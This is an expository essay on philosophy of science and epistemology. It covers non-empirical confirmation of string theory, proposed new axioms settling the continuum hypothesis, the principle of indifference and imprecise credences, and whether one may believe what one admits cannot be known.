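Physicists face this problem with string theory, which aims to unify the fundamental forces. It describes the world as made of tiny strings and membranes in a space with extra dimensions, which are too small for any practical particle detector to reveal. Dawid (2017) argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that physicists can still have good reasons to trust such a theory.

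Dawid, a philosopher of science, looks for support in observations about the history of research. Physicists have searched hard for an alternative to string theory and have not found one. Earlier theories in the same field that met similar conditions often passed their tests later. String theory also turned out to explain things that its inventors were not trying to explain, and its supporters cite the entropy of black holes. Dawid does not rely on elegance or simplicity, because he thinks that nobody has a clear way to measure them and that the claim that they lead to successful theories is a dogma unless observation supports it.

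In each case, Dawid argues, the observation suggests that the theory physicists have found has few possible rivals, and so is more likely to succeed. Suppose that physicists have a credence of 0.5 that there are few possible rivals. If there are few, string theory has a 0.6 chance of success, and if there are many, a 0.1 chance. Their overall credence in its success is then 0.35. Suppose that a long search then fails to find a rival, and that this had a probability of 0.8 if there are few and 0.2 if there are many. By Bayes' rule, their credence that there are few rises to 0.8, and their credence that the theory will succeed rises to 0.5.

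The weak point is the figure of 0.2. If the problem is so hard that physicists would probably miss the rivals even if there were many, the figure might also be 0.8, and then the failed search would not be evidence either way. Dawid therefore says that each of his arguments is weak alone and that at least two are needed together. A good record of earlier successes, for instance, would suggest that physicists do not usually miss rivals. He also accepts that non-empirical confirmation has never been conclusive in any science.

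In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the mathematical cosmologist Ellis and the astrophysicist Silk reject this approach. They argue that we cannot know that there are no alternatives, since we may not have found them. They add that there may be no need for a unified theory if gravity is different in kind from the other forces. They want physicists to say what evidence would persuade them to abandon a theory, and they consider a theory unscientific if no evidence would. Supersymmetry, a symmetry between types of particle that is central to string theory, predicts partner particles that the Large Hadron Collider has not found, but its supporters can always say that the partners are too heavy to have appeared yet.

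The Italian physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory of gravity, adds in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. He thinks scientists pile up other arguments for what they already believe, and so need experiments. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) questions the historical record. General relativity should be one of Dawid's precedents, but Einstein was checking it against Mercury's orbit while he developed it, and there were other theories at the time.

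Ellis and Silk also criticize the multiverse, the hypothesis that there are countless other universes in which the constants of nature take different values. It would explain why the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion, is about 120 powers of ten smaller than quantum theory predicts. If every value occurs somewhere, some universes will have one that allows life, and we could only live in one of those universes. Ellis and Silk object that supporters could give this explanation whatever astronomers observed. The objection has force under Bayes' rule, because an observation does not support a theory that would have made any other observation just as probable. Some versions do rule out possible observations. The physicist Leonard Susskind's version would be false if space turned out to have negative curvature, though this would not refute the others.

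Other universes are as far out of reach as the vanished galaxy, but the case for them is weaker. Well-tested laws imply that the galaxy exists, while the multiverse, as Ellis and Silk point out, depends on string theory and on speculative ways of producing universes with different physics. Even if Dawid's arguments succeeded, they would not make the two cases equally strong, because they support a theory's viability and not its truth. He calls a theory viable if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect within a given range of experiments. Two theories that agree about our universe but disagree about whether there are others are therefore equally viable, and choosing between them would again depend on something like simplicity. Dawid's method thus applies mainly to claims that physicists have not yet tested and does little for claims that nobody could ever test.

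After Ellis and Silk called for a conference, physicists and philosophers met in Munich to discuss these issues but did not settle them. Wolchover (2026) refers to a "forever war" over string theory in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* Dawid holds in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that the arguments for the theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago, and that nobody can expect tests of its characteristic predictions in the foreseeable future.

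*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines how far Dawid's approach can support naturalness, the idea that a good theory should not need finely tuned constants. It finds that the past successes of naturalness support only the part that already had a sound basis, not the part that physicists dispute. Anyone who cites a theory's track record faces the same difficulty, because the earlier cases must resemble the disputed one in relevant respects.

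### Should mathematicians adopt an axiom for its consequences?

The continuum hypothesis raises a similar problem in mathematics, with proofs in place of observations. In 1938 Gödel showed that any universe of sets that obeys the standard axioms contains a narrower one, L, in which the hypothesis is true. L contains only sets that one can define in stages from earlier ones. In 1963 Cohen invented forcing, a method of extending a universe of sets by adding new ones, and used it to produce a universe in which the hypothesis is false. The standard axioms therefore neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the most widely accepted additions to the axioms do not settle it either, as Blue reports in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?*

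Gödel thought that mathematicians should look for new axioms and judge them partly by their consequences, much as physicists judge hypotheses about things they cannot see. The axiom of choice is a precedent. It says that, for any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick one member from each, even without a rule for picking. Many mathematicians accept it because so much of mathematics uses it.

Under the forcing axioms, one group of candidates, the universe of sets already contains roughly much of what forcing could add. The strongest, Martin's Maximum, has many consequences in other parts of mathematics, according to *Compactness for small cardinals in mathematics* (2025). It also implies that there is exactly one size between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line, so the continuum hypothesis is false. The set theorist Hugh Woodin had proposed another axiom, (\*), that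 gives the same answer. *Nairian Models* (2025) recounts David Asperó and Ralf Schindler's proof that a strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies (\*). Dawid counts this kind of unexpected connection in a theory's favour. But both axioms are meant to make the universe of sets as rich as possible, so their agreement may only reflect this shared aim.

Woodin later changed sides. He now hopes to define "Ultimate L", a universe as orderly as Gödel's L but with room for the very large infinities that L excludes. The continuum hypothesis would be true in it. Under his proposed axiom, Ultimate L is the universe of all sets. Scientific American (2013) reported that the axiom's supporters expect it to bring order to the study of infinity, though it may have few consequences for traditional branches of mathematics. Set theorists who want useful tools therefore tend to favour axioms that refute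 the hypothesis, while those who want a fully described universe may favour one that implies it.

Blue discusses an objection by the philosopher Lingamneni, who thinks that supporters of this approach would welcome any answer. Mathematicians who worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, hoped it was true but had to allow that it might be false. Lingamneni argues that if nobody fears a similar disappointment about the continuum hypothesis, that is because people do not really think there is a fact to discover. Blue replies that proof is the only test of truth mathematicians have in any area, so it is a mistake to ask whether an axiom also matches some independent universe of sets. On this view, a solution to the continuum problem would be like a solution to any other mathematical problem, though Blue leaves open whether there is one.

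Woodin's programme now faces a challenge from within set theory. In 2024 Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke described a new type of infinite size, the exacting cardinal. If an exacting cardinal can consistently exist above an extendible cardinal, another very large type, two of Woodin's central conjectures are false. One of them, the HOD Conjecture, is roughly the claim that if there is an extendible cardinal, the universe of sets must closely resemble the part of it definable from ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. In *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Woodin said he was not persuaded by the new cardinals. Lücke and Poveda (2026), in *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals*, still list as open whether the standard axioms rule out this combination. If they do not, Woodin would lose his main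 argument for the continuum hypothesis, but this would not show that the hypothesis is false.

Mumford and Friedman's *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026) instead proposes axioms based on an argument that Christopher Freiling published in 1986. Two people throw darts at a line, and neither throw can influence the other. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the points on the line can be ordered so that only countably many (no more than there are whole numbers) come before any given point. A random dart has no chance of hitting such a small set, so the second dart should not land on a point that comes before the first dart's point. By the same reasoning, the first should not land on a point that comes before the second's. But if the darts land on different points, one of the points must come before the other.

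The argument relies on our intuitions about chance for sets so irregular that standard probability theory assigns them no probability. Mumford and Friedman accept this and adopt a stronger version of Freiling's axiom that contradicts the full axiom of choice. They keep only a weaker form of choice and consider this a small loss, because the full axiom produces sets with no connection to the physical world. Those who regard the axiom of choice as indispensable will see this contradiction as a reason to reject the stronger version of Freiling's axiom.

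Hamkins thinks that the continuum hypothesis is neither true nor false, and argues in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024) that its standing depends partly on historical accident. He imagines that Newton and Leibniz had explained calculus more clearly, by placing infinitely small quantities in a second number system that extends the ordinary one and obeys the same laws. Every gap in the new system that one can describe with countably many numbers would contain further numbers. Mathematicians would have used this system for centuries and eventually wanted axioms to show that there is only one such system. The standard axioms cannot show this. If we add the continuum hypothesis, there is exactly one smallest system of this kind, and if the hypothesis is false, there are several. Hamkins argues that mathematicians in that history would have adopted the hypothesis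 as indispensable and come to find it obvious.

As Hamkins acknowledges, the system does have a unique version without the continuum hypothesis if "smallest" means that a copy of it fits inside every other, so his imaginary mathematicians might have needed the hypothesis less than he suggests. But his example also threatens any attempt to support an axiom by its consequences. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person receives her evidence doesn't affect her final beliefs. If two communities know the same theorems and disagree about an axiom only because they learned the theorems in a different order, something other than evidence explains the disagreement. Someone who thinks that the hypothesis is either true or false can say that familiarity has misled at least one community, and that both should reconsider all the theorems together. Set theorists still have no agreed way to do so.

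## If there is no evidence either way, is the answer fifty-fifty?

Bayes' rule governs how a person's credences should change, but not where they should start. When nothing favours either side, many people give each side an even chance. The principle of indifference makes this a rule. If a person has no more reason to expect one possibility than another, she should have the same credence in both. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the principle. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Roger White say only that claims deserve equal credence when the evidence supports them equally. Richard Pettigrew defends the stronger version, on which a person with no evidence must treat all the possibilities she recognizes as equally supported.

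The principle gives a sensible answer about Caesar's hairs. His Roman biographer Suetonius reports that he was going bald, which bears on how many hairs he had but hardly on whether the number was even. Suppose any total between 20,000 and 80,000 is possible, and neighbouring totals such as 41,306 and 41,307 are almost equally likely. Then the even totals together are almost exactly as likely as the odd ones. A different guess about how bald he was would give the same result, unless it included a serious chance that he had no hair at all, since zero is even. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) has a similar example. We have very little evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but we should clearly be about 50 per cent confident that it was.

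In these cases, what we know about large numbers supports the even split. The fact that a claim is either true or false doesn't support one by itself. A die will either land on three or not, but if that justified a credence of 1/2 in each of the six faces, the credences would add up to 3 instead of 1.

### The mystery square

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), White describes a square that we know only to be at most two feet wide. Its width is either under one foot or between one and two feet, and nothing favours either, so our credence that it is under one foot wide should seemingly be 1/2. But its area is under one square foot, between one and two, between two and three, or between three and four. Nothing favours any of these either, so our credence that its area is under one square foot should seemingly be 1/4. A square is less than one foot wide exactly when its area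 is less than one square foot, so dividing our confidence equally among the possibilities gives two different credences in the same claim.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses an older version of the puzzle from van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubic boxes up to two metres wide. Dividing the possibilities by volume would give a third answer, 1/8. According to Bradley, one popular response is to divide the possibilities in the terms in which the problem is stated. On this response, someone who hears that a factory makes boxes of random width should start from width and work out her credences about area from that.

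Dividing belief equally among the possibilities makes our credence in "God exists" depend on how we phrase the question. If we ask whether God exists or not, the answer is 1/2. If we ask what, if anything, created the universe, we might list no creator, a good one, an indifferent one, a malicious one and a committee of several, which gives the good creator 1/5. The two-way division also leads to a contradiction if we use it more than once. It gives a credence of 1/2 each to a sole good creator, a sole indifferent creator and a sole malicious creator. At most one of the three can exist, so these credences should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 1.5. We can't solve the problem by using the finest possible division, because there isn't one. Every kind of god comes in further varieties, and so does every kind of godless universe. The shape of a die gives us a reason to treat its six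 faces alike, but we know nothing comparable about how universes come to have creators or to lack them.

White thinks the principle survives all this. Suppose the evidence really did support the two width ranges equally and the four area ranges equally. Then it would support "the area is between one and two" as well as "the area is under one". The latter is the same claim as "the width is under one foot", which the evidence would support as well as "the width is between one and two feet", or equivalently "the area is between one and four". So the evidence would support "between one and two" as well as "between one and four", which is absurd, because the second range includes the first and more. This argument doesn't mention credences, so the mistake must lie in our judgments about which claims the evidence supports equally, not in the principle that equal support calls for equal credence.

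This frees the principle from contradiction but makes it much less useful. We can no longer use it to decide how confident to be about the square until somebody explains which of the judgments was wrong, and White's argument does not identify it. The argument requires equal support to carry over from one pair of claims to the next, and Greg Novack denies that it always does. Christopher Meacham, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also concludes that White's defence fails.

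The evidence may also favour neither claim and yet not support them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a test for this in the case of preferences. If a person values two things equally, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it. If she cannot compare them, it may make no difference. The same test works for evidence. Suppose we learn that the mystery square is at most 1.99 feet wide, instead of at most two. Someone who thought the two halves of the range equally likely should now lean towards the smaller square. Most people probably wouldn't, which suggests that they never thought the two halves equally likely.

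Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and concludes that complete ignorance cannot be expressed as a probability at all. On his account, a completely ignorant person believes "the creator is good", "the creator is malicious" and "the creator is good or malicious" to the same degree. Probabilities cannot behave like that unless all three are zero, because the probability of the last claim is the sum of the other two.

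### Russell's teapot

Many atheists would say that the two sides do not start out equal. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for this in *Is There a God?* (1952). He imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for our best telescopes to reveal, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but if he then said that nobody may therefore doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He held that it is a mistake to expect sceptics to disprove a dogma when those who teach it have not proved it.

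Russell was right about who bears the burden of proof, but a burden of proof is a rule about who must argue. A jury that acquits for lack of evidence need not believe that the defendant is innocent. If Russell fails to make his case, we have no reason to believe in the teapot, and that alone would leave us neutral. Yet hardly anyone is neutral about it because, as the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in a newspaper interview, *Is Atheism Irrational?* (2014), we have a great deal of evidence against the teapot. As far as we know, a teapot could get into orbit only if some country with a space programme put it there, and we would probably have heard. In 1952 nobody had launched anything into orbit. By contrast, Plantinga said, nobody concludes that the number of stars is odd just because we have no good evidence that it is even.

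Lack of evidence counts against a claim only when the evidence was more likely to turn up if the claim were true. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and that a search would find a certain piece of evidence with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If she searches and does not find it, that result had a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so by Bayes' rule her credence falls to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Failing to see Russell's teapot through a telescope does not count against its existence, since he stipulated that it is too small to see. What we know about teapots does count against it, as does the absence of any news that one was launched.

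If a claim gives us no reason to expect evidence, failing to find any doesn't make it less probable. For example, a creator who started the universe and never intervened again would leave it looking just as atheists expect. By contrast, the Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg argues that a God who wants everyone to know him would not leave sincere, open-minded people in doubt, so the existence of such doubters is evidence that no such God exists. Theists reply that God may have reasons to stay hidden, perhaps to leave people free. But "God exists and stays hidden for a good reason" is a more specific claim than "God exists" and cannot be more probable, so the reply helps only if such reasons were fairly likely to begin with.

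The remaining question is whether God, like the teapot, is improbable before anyone looks for evidence. An atheist can say that every mind we know of depends on a brain, so a mind without a body conflicts with experience much as a teapot in orbit that nobody launched does. Theists answer that experience covers only things inside the universe, and that a creator, unlike a teapot, would explain something. Many also say there is evidence for God. Agnostics can accept Russell's point about the burden of proof and add that it falls on anyone who makes a claim, including the atheist who claims that there is no God. They need not think the chances are even. Russell had said in 1947 that he would call himself an agnostic to philosophers, because he could not disprove God, and an atheist to the general public, because he could not disprove the Homeric gods either.

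### Confidence as a range

Perhaps an agnostic should not have an exact credence. Elga rejects this idea but gives an example that makes it attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? Any exact figure, such as 54 per cent, seems unwarranted, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better placed to choose one. Elga notes that many people react the same way to the claim that there is a God.

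On the alternative view, a person's confidence is imprecise, and a set of probability functions represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences about everything. If the members' credences in a claim run from 0.1 to 0.8, that is the person's range. She is more confident of one claim than of another if every member is. This view can separate how much evidence she has from how evenly it is balanced. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads should have a credence very close to 0.5 in heads on the next toss. Someone who knows only that a coin may be heavily biased in either direction could have a wide range around 0.5.

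Van Fraassen applied this to agnosticism in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). According to Bradley Monton's abstract on PhilArchive, van Fraassen proposed that a person is agnostic about a claim if the lower limit of her range for it is zero. The proposal suits van Fraassen's view of theories about electrons. Nobody can be more confident of such a theory than of what it implies about observable things, so that confidence sets the top of the range. An agnostic sees nothing that obliges her to set the bottom above zero.

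Alan Hájek disputed this proposal in *Agnosticism Meets Bayesianism* (1998), and van Fraassen replied the same year. Monton also found it inadequate, although he defended van Fraassen's view of science against a related criticism. Bayes' rule updates a starting credence by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, reports Hájek's observation that a range with zero at the bottom will therefore always have zero at the bottom, whatever the person experiences. Hájek later used such ranges in an objection to Pascal and argued that rationality permits them. Duncan, who is not a believer, calls them dogmatic. He can imagine things that would change his mind, such as a booming voice from above followed by the parting of a sea in front of many witnesses.

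### Evidence that changes nothing

The problem is worse if the range runs all the way from 0 to 1, as some philosophers recommend for a person with no evidence. Suppose she learns something that is nine times as probable if the claim is true as it would be if the claim were false. A committee member whose credence was x now has a credence of

9x / (1 + 8x)

The member at 0.1 moves to 0.5 and the member at 0.5 moves to 0.9, but the members at 0 and 1 stay where they are. Every value y in between is still occupied, by the member who started at y / (9 − 8y). So the range still runs from 0 to 1, even though every member between the endpoints has become more confident. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A person whose range had been 0.2 to 0.8 would not have this problem, because her range would move to about 0.69 to 0.97.

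Leaving out the end points does not help, because the range of values strictly between 0 and 1 is also the same after the evidence as before. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. Somebody draws a marble four billion times, putting it back each time, and always gets a green one. A person who began with the full range for "all the marbles are green" still has the full range, although she should obviously be confident that they are all green.

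Rinard also argues that the full range is wrong before any evidence arrives. Suppose you are certain that one urn, GREEN, contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colours in another, MYSTERY. You should be more confident of drawing green from GREEN than from MYSTERY, so every committee member must give green from MYSTERY a probability below 1. The same reasoning with an urn of 999,999 green marbles and one white one rules out the values just below 1. People who favour the full range may think that nothing constrains belief when there is no evidence, but Rinard replies that someone without evidence ought to be far from certain, and that this is a constraint.

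Miriam Schoenfield's version of the argument, which Rinard also gives, applies directly to God. Without evidence, a person should be more confident that there is a creator than that there is a good creator, because the first claim follows from the second but not the reverse. Every committee member must then give a creator a higher probability than a good creator, so none can give a creator 0. Even if the full range is right for some claims about which we know nothing, it cannot be right for both of these.

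But a narrower range needs end points, and it would be odd if the evidence could fix a lower limit of exactly 0.1 but not a credence of exactly 0.3. Rinard therefore suggests using a range only to exclude values. Saying that a person's confidence lies between 0.00001 and 0.99999 would rule out every value outside those limits and imply nothing about the values inside. She suspects that no formal description of a person's beliefs can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

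Bradley defends imprecise credences by blaming inertia on stubborn members of the committee. He considers a coin of unknown bias, and members whose credence in heads on the next toss, after h heads in n tosses, is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

Here γ is the member's starting credence and λ measures stubbornness. After seven heads in ten tosses, a member who started at 0.5 with λ = 2 moves to 0.67, while one with λ = 1,000 moves only to 0.502. If the committee has members of every degree of stubbornness, its range never narrows, because the evidence always leaves some members almost unmoved. If λ can be at most 2, the range still covers everything between 0 and 1 before any tosses, but after seven heads in ten it runs only from 0.58 to 0.75. So members with extreme opinions don't stop the range from narrowing if they give those opinions up easily. In Rinard's urn, by contrast, a member who starts close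 enough to zero needs billions of draws to be persuaded.

Bradley's committee also handles the box factory problem, because its opinions do not depend on how we divide the possibilities. No single probability function can avoid that dependence and still learn from evidence. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart think Bradley cannot justify excluding the stubborn members. If the committee should include every opinion that the evidence and the principles of rationality allow, a limit on stubbornness looks arbitrary. Bradley answers that the limit can reflect how much risk of error a person is willing to take, which is an attitude rather than evidence.

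His solution relies on a series of similar trials, and there are no repeated trials for God's existence or for the number of hairs on a dead man's head. For complete ignorance, Bradley accepts the full range from 0 to 1 and thinks it appropriate that evidence doesn't change it. That is reasonable for a claim that no evidence could ever bear on, since there is then nothing the opinion fails to respond to. But for most agnostics, God's existence is not such a claim. Anyone who agrees with Duncan about the voice and the sea needs a range whose lower end is above 0.

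### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities for a claim. In his example, you know in advance that you will be offered two bets on some claim H, one right after the other. On bet A you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On bet B you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. If you take both, you are certain to gain $5. You may prefer to take only one if you are confident enough about H, but it makes no sense to refuse both.

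A person with an exact credence never refuses both bets, because A is worth taking if her credence in H is below 0.6, and B if it is above 0.4. But if her range for H is 0.1 to 0.8, some committee members favour A and others oppose it, so it seems that she may refuse it, and likewise B. She may therefore refuse both and give up a certain $5.

Her defenders could add a rule that she should bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga replies that if her evidence is too vague to fix an exact credence, it is just as strange for it to fix an exact price. Her defenders could also say that she should decide about the two bets together. But once she has refused A, that bet is in the past, and her opinion about B has not changed. Isaac Levi, an early advocate of imprecise credences, accepts that she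 may refuse both, since he sees no reason why she should follow the same committee member each time. Elga has no further argument against this. He asks readers to imagine such a person and agree that she is not perfectly rational.

He does not claim that the evidence always fixes an exact credence. His argument is compatible with one agnostic reasonably having a credence of 0.3 in God's existence and another 0.6. It also doesn't matter much that nobody could settle a bet on God or on Caesar's hairs. The founders of the distant colony could never settle a bet on its survival either, and they would have to decide whether to launch the ship even if they had a wide range of credences.

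## May one believe what one admits cannot be known?

Someone with a credence of 0.6 in God's existence thinks it likely that God exists but does not take it to be true. An agnostic theist does take it to be true, while holding that nobody knows it, or even that nobody could. An agnostic atheist believes that there is no God and likewise holds that nobody knows this or that nobody could. A mathematician can also believe that the continuum hypothesis is false while doubting that anyone could ever know it.

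The agnostic theist's two beliefs, that God exists and that this cannot be known, do not contradict each other. If there are unknowable truths, as Fitch's proof suggests, God's existence could be one of them, and both beliefs would then be true. The harder question is whether she can reasonably hold the first while she holds the second. In *What is Wrong with Agnostic Belief*, Avnur (2020) admits that it can seem perverse to conclude that no evidence could support a claim and then believe it anyway, but argues that it need not be irrational.

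### Moore's two sentences

The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do", although the sentence could be true. He found "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" absurd as well. In his view, anyone who flatly states something implies that she knows it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what she implies by stating the first. "God exists, but I don't know that God exists" has the same form.

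Timothy Williamson made this into a rule, the knowledge norm of assertion, under which one must assert a claim only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives some of the evidence for it. A listener can respond to almost any statement with "How do you know?", and the speaker cannot avoid the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If someone asks whether John is in his office, a person who is unsure says "I don't know", although the question was about John, not her knowledge.

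Williamson thinks belief is the inner counterpart of assertion, so one should believe, as well as assert, only what one knows. On this knowledge norm of belief, it is unreasonable to believe something while knowing that one does not know it, and mere belief is "a kind of botched knowing". Michael Huemer and Declan Smithies also defend knowledge norms of belief. Huemer argues that Moore's sentences seem absurd even to someone who only thinks them, and that the norm explains why.

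Cowie, in *Do Constitutive Norms on Belief Explain Moore's Paradox*, doubts that a norm on belief can explain the absurdity without a further principle about what is wrong with breaking the norm, and finds problems with all the obvious candidates for that principle. Someone who believes something on slightly too little evidence has also broken a norm, but nobody would call her belief absurd.

Moore's two sentences also differ in whether someone can believe them and be right. Anyone who believes "dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do" believes that dogs bark, which makes the second half false. But "God exists, but I don't know that God exists" can be true when someone believes it. She cannot know it, though, because she would then both know and not know that God exists, by the same steps as in Fitch's proof. So a belief of this form is bound to fail if belief aims at knowledge, but it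 may succeed if belief aims only at truth.

### The lottery ticket

Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. The draw is over, but you have not heard the result. The odds are 999,999 to 1 that your ticket lost, yet most people would hesitate to say flatly "my ticket lost", and many would deny that you know it. Defenders of the knowledge norms say that people hesitate because they do not know that the ticket lost.

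The belief also leads to bad decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. A ticket holder reasons that her ticket is a loser, so it is worth nothing and she should sell it for a cent. On average the ticket is worth 50 cents. Her mistake is using "my ticket is a loser" as a premise instead of "my ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing".

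Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, uses a similar lottery to separate belief from high credence. Lottie has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, but she is careful not to believe that it will. When it wins, she has not been mistaken, as she would have been if she had believed it would lose. Williamson argues that even a credence of 1 is not enough for belief. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, the probability of getting only heads is 0, but so is the probability of any other exact sequence, and one of them will occur. Anyone who ruled out every outcome with a probability of 0 would rule out all of them.

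Williamson holds that to believe a claim is to be disposed to rely on it when deciding what to do, roughly as if one knew it. In *Knowledge-first believing the unknowable*, Wimmer (2019) points out that such definitions have trouble with claims that nobody could know. Jess may believe that Aristotle was Plato, but since this is impossible, it is unclear what she would do if she knew it. Wimmer proposes that she treats the claim as she would treat some knowable claim that she knew. People can therefore believe unknowable claims, but this does not settle whether they should.

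The lottery case shows that a high probability does not always justify belief, but it does not show that only knowledge justifies belief. Newspapers misprint results more often than one time in a million, yet someone who reads that her ticket lost may believe it. What the newspaper prints depends on the result of the draw, while the odds would have been the same if her ticket had won. An opponent of the knowledge norm can say that belief requires evidence that depends on the facts in this way, and that such evidence may still fall short of knowledge.

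### Rosenkranz's proposal

In *The Structure of Justification*, Sven Rosenkranz links justification to knowledge less directly, through the idea of being in a position to know. A person is in a position to know something if the fact is open to her view, even if she has not yet noticed it. If Kp means "she is in a position to know that p" and ¬ means "not", then p is justified for her if and only if ¬K¬Kp. That is, even if knowing p is beyond her, she is not in a position to know that this is so.

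The double negative allows for justified beliefs that are not knowledge. Someone wired into a perfect simulation is not in a position to know that she has hands, because she sees only simulated ones. But she cannot discover that she is not in a position to know this, so the claim is justified for her.

Now take a claim p that somebody recognizes as unknowable.

1. She is in a position to know that nobody can know p.
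2. It follows that she is not in a position to know p.
3. Rosenkranz assumes an idealized thinker, who is in a position to know whatever follows logically from something she is in a position to know. So she is in a position to know that she is not in a position to know p: K¬Kp.
4. By the definition, p is not justified for her.

If nobody can know that p is false either, the same steps show that disbelief is not justified. Someone who really knows that nobody can settle whether God exists should therefore be neutral. The lottery ticket holder should also be neutral about the result, because she can tell that she is not in a position to know it.

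The first step requires more than believing that nobody can know p. Comte believed that nobody could know the chemistry of the stars, but he could not have known this, because it was false. He could still tell that he had no evidence about it himself, which is enough for the third step. But an agnostic theist might also be wrong about her own position. Plantinga has argued that if God exists, people probably have a natural capacity to know it. If so, she may be in a position to know that God exists without realizing it, in which case the argument does not apply to her.

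Rosenkranz's stronger principle for such cases is that if a person is justified in thinking that she is not in a position to know p, then p is not justified for her, even if she is in fact in a position to know it. This depends on the assumption that whenever a claim is justified for someone, she is in a position to know that it is justified. Williamson has argued that almost any condition can hold without our being in a position to know that it does, and Smith, in *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition*, questions whether Rosenkranz can make an exception for justification.

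Mona Simion raises a different objection in her Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Justification as Ignorance*, the book in which Rosenkranz develops his proposal. In her example, Mary repeatedly sees her partner holding hands with a colleague and is glad that he is making friends. Because of her wishful thinking, Mary is never in a position to know that she does not know he is faithful, so the definition seems to make her belief that he is faithful justified. Rosenkranz replies that he is describing thinkers free of such biases. Simion's objection does not help the agnostic theist, because it is directed at the claim that this kind of ignorance is enough for justification, while the argument against the theist relies only on the claim that justification requires it.

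To avoid this, she must deny that requirement. Rosenkranz supports it by arguing that if a person can tell that her evidence is not good enough for knowledge, something in her situation must outweigh or undermine that evidence. This is doubtful. A historian may conclude from several good documents that a letter is genuine while admitting that she does not know it, because a better document could still turn up. Her admission does not make the documents any less convincing, and her belief seems reasonable.

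### Truth and weak belief

According to *The Nought Belief Paradox* (Shackel 2014), Bernard Williams suggested in 1973 that belief aims at truth, and later philosophers have tried to make this precise. David Velleman, for example, holds that a belief is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false. By this standard, the agnostic theist's belief is correct if God exists, whether or not anyone can know it.

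Avnur argues against the knowledge norm on the grounds that false beliefs can be justified. He imagines having very good evidence that his wife is a Catholic, when she has hidden her religion for years. His belief is not knowledge, but it would have been irrational not to hold it. Defenders of the norm usually answer that the believer has broken the rule but has an excuse, because he reasonably thought that he knew. The agnostic theist cannot use this excuse, since she admits that she does not know. The historian's case is therefore more useful to her than the deceived husband's.

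Another defence is that ordinary belief requires much less than philosophers suppose. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that believing something is merely thinking it likely, while asserting it requires near-complete confidence. The sentence "Mary believes it's raining, but she's not sure it's raining" is not odd. Someone asked "Which team do you believe will win the league?" may name a team she gives only a 30 per cent chance, as long as she gives every other team less.

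Williamson accepts that "believe" often has a weak sense but denies that it always does. A preacher who says "You've got to believe that Jesus can save you" is asking the congregation to do more than consider it likely. Someone whose credence in rain rises from 0.49 to 0.51 will plan her day much as before, so if that change were enough for her to start believing it will rain, belief would explain little of what people do. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, also argues that strong belief is an everyday notion, not a philosophers' invention.

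An agnostic theist who means only that God's existence is likely has no conflict to resolve, because, like the person with a credence of 0.6, she does not hold the belief that caused the difficulty. Avnur looks for a position in between. An agnostic believer may be pretty sure that God exists, and this can explain what she does, just as a man may climb a tree because he is fairly confident that there is gold in a bird's nest. But she must admit that she could be wrong, and she may not use "God exists" as an unqualified premise.

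### Believing without asserting

Affirming a claim can mean stating it publicly or assenting to it privately. If only stating it requires knowledge, Moore's second sentence is absurd to say but not always unreasonable to believe. The agnostic theist may then believe that God exists and tell people that she believes it, but she may not answer "Does God exist?" with a plain "yes" or teach God's existence to children as a fact. The opening words of the Christian creeds, "I believe", would suit her better than "God exists". Huxley's rule of 1889 similarly limited what people may claim, not what they may believe.

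Even this restriction may be too strict. The American philosopher Sanford Goldberg wants to allow for the assertions philosophers make in seminars when they defend disputed views that they may not know to be true. A theologian in a debate could claim the same freedom, provided her listeners understand the convention.

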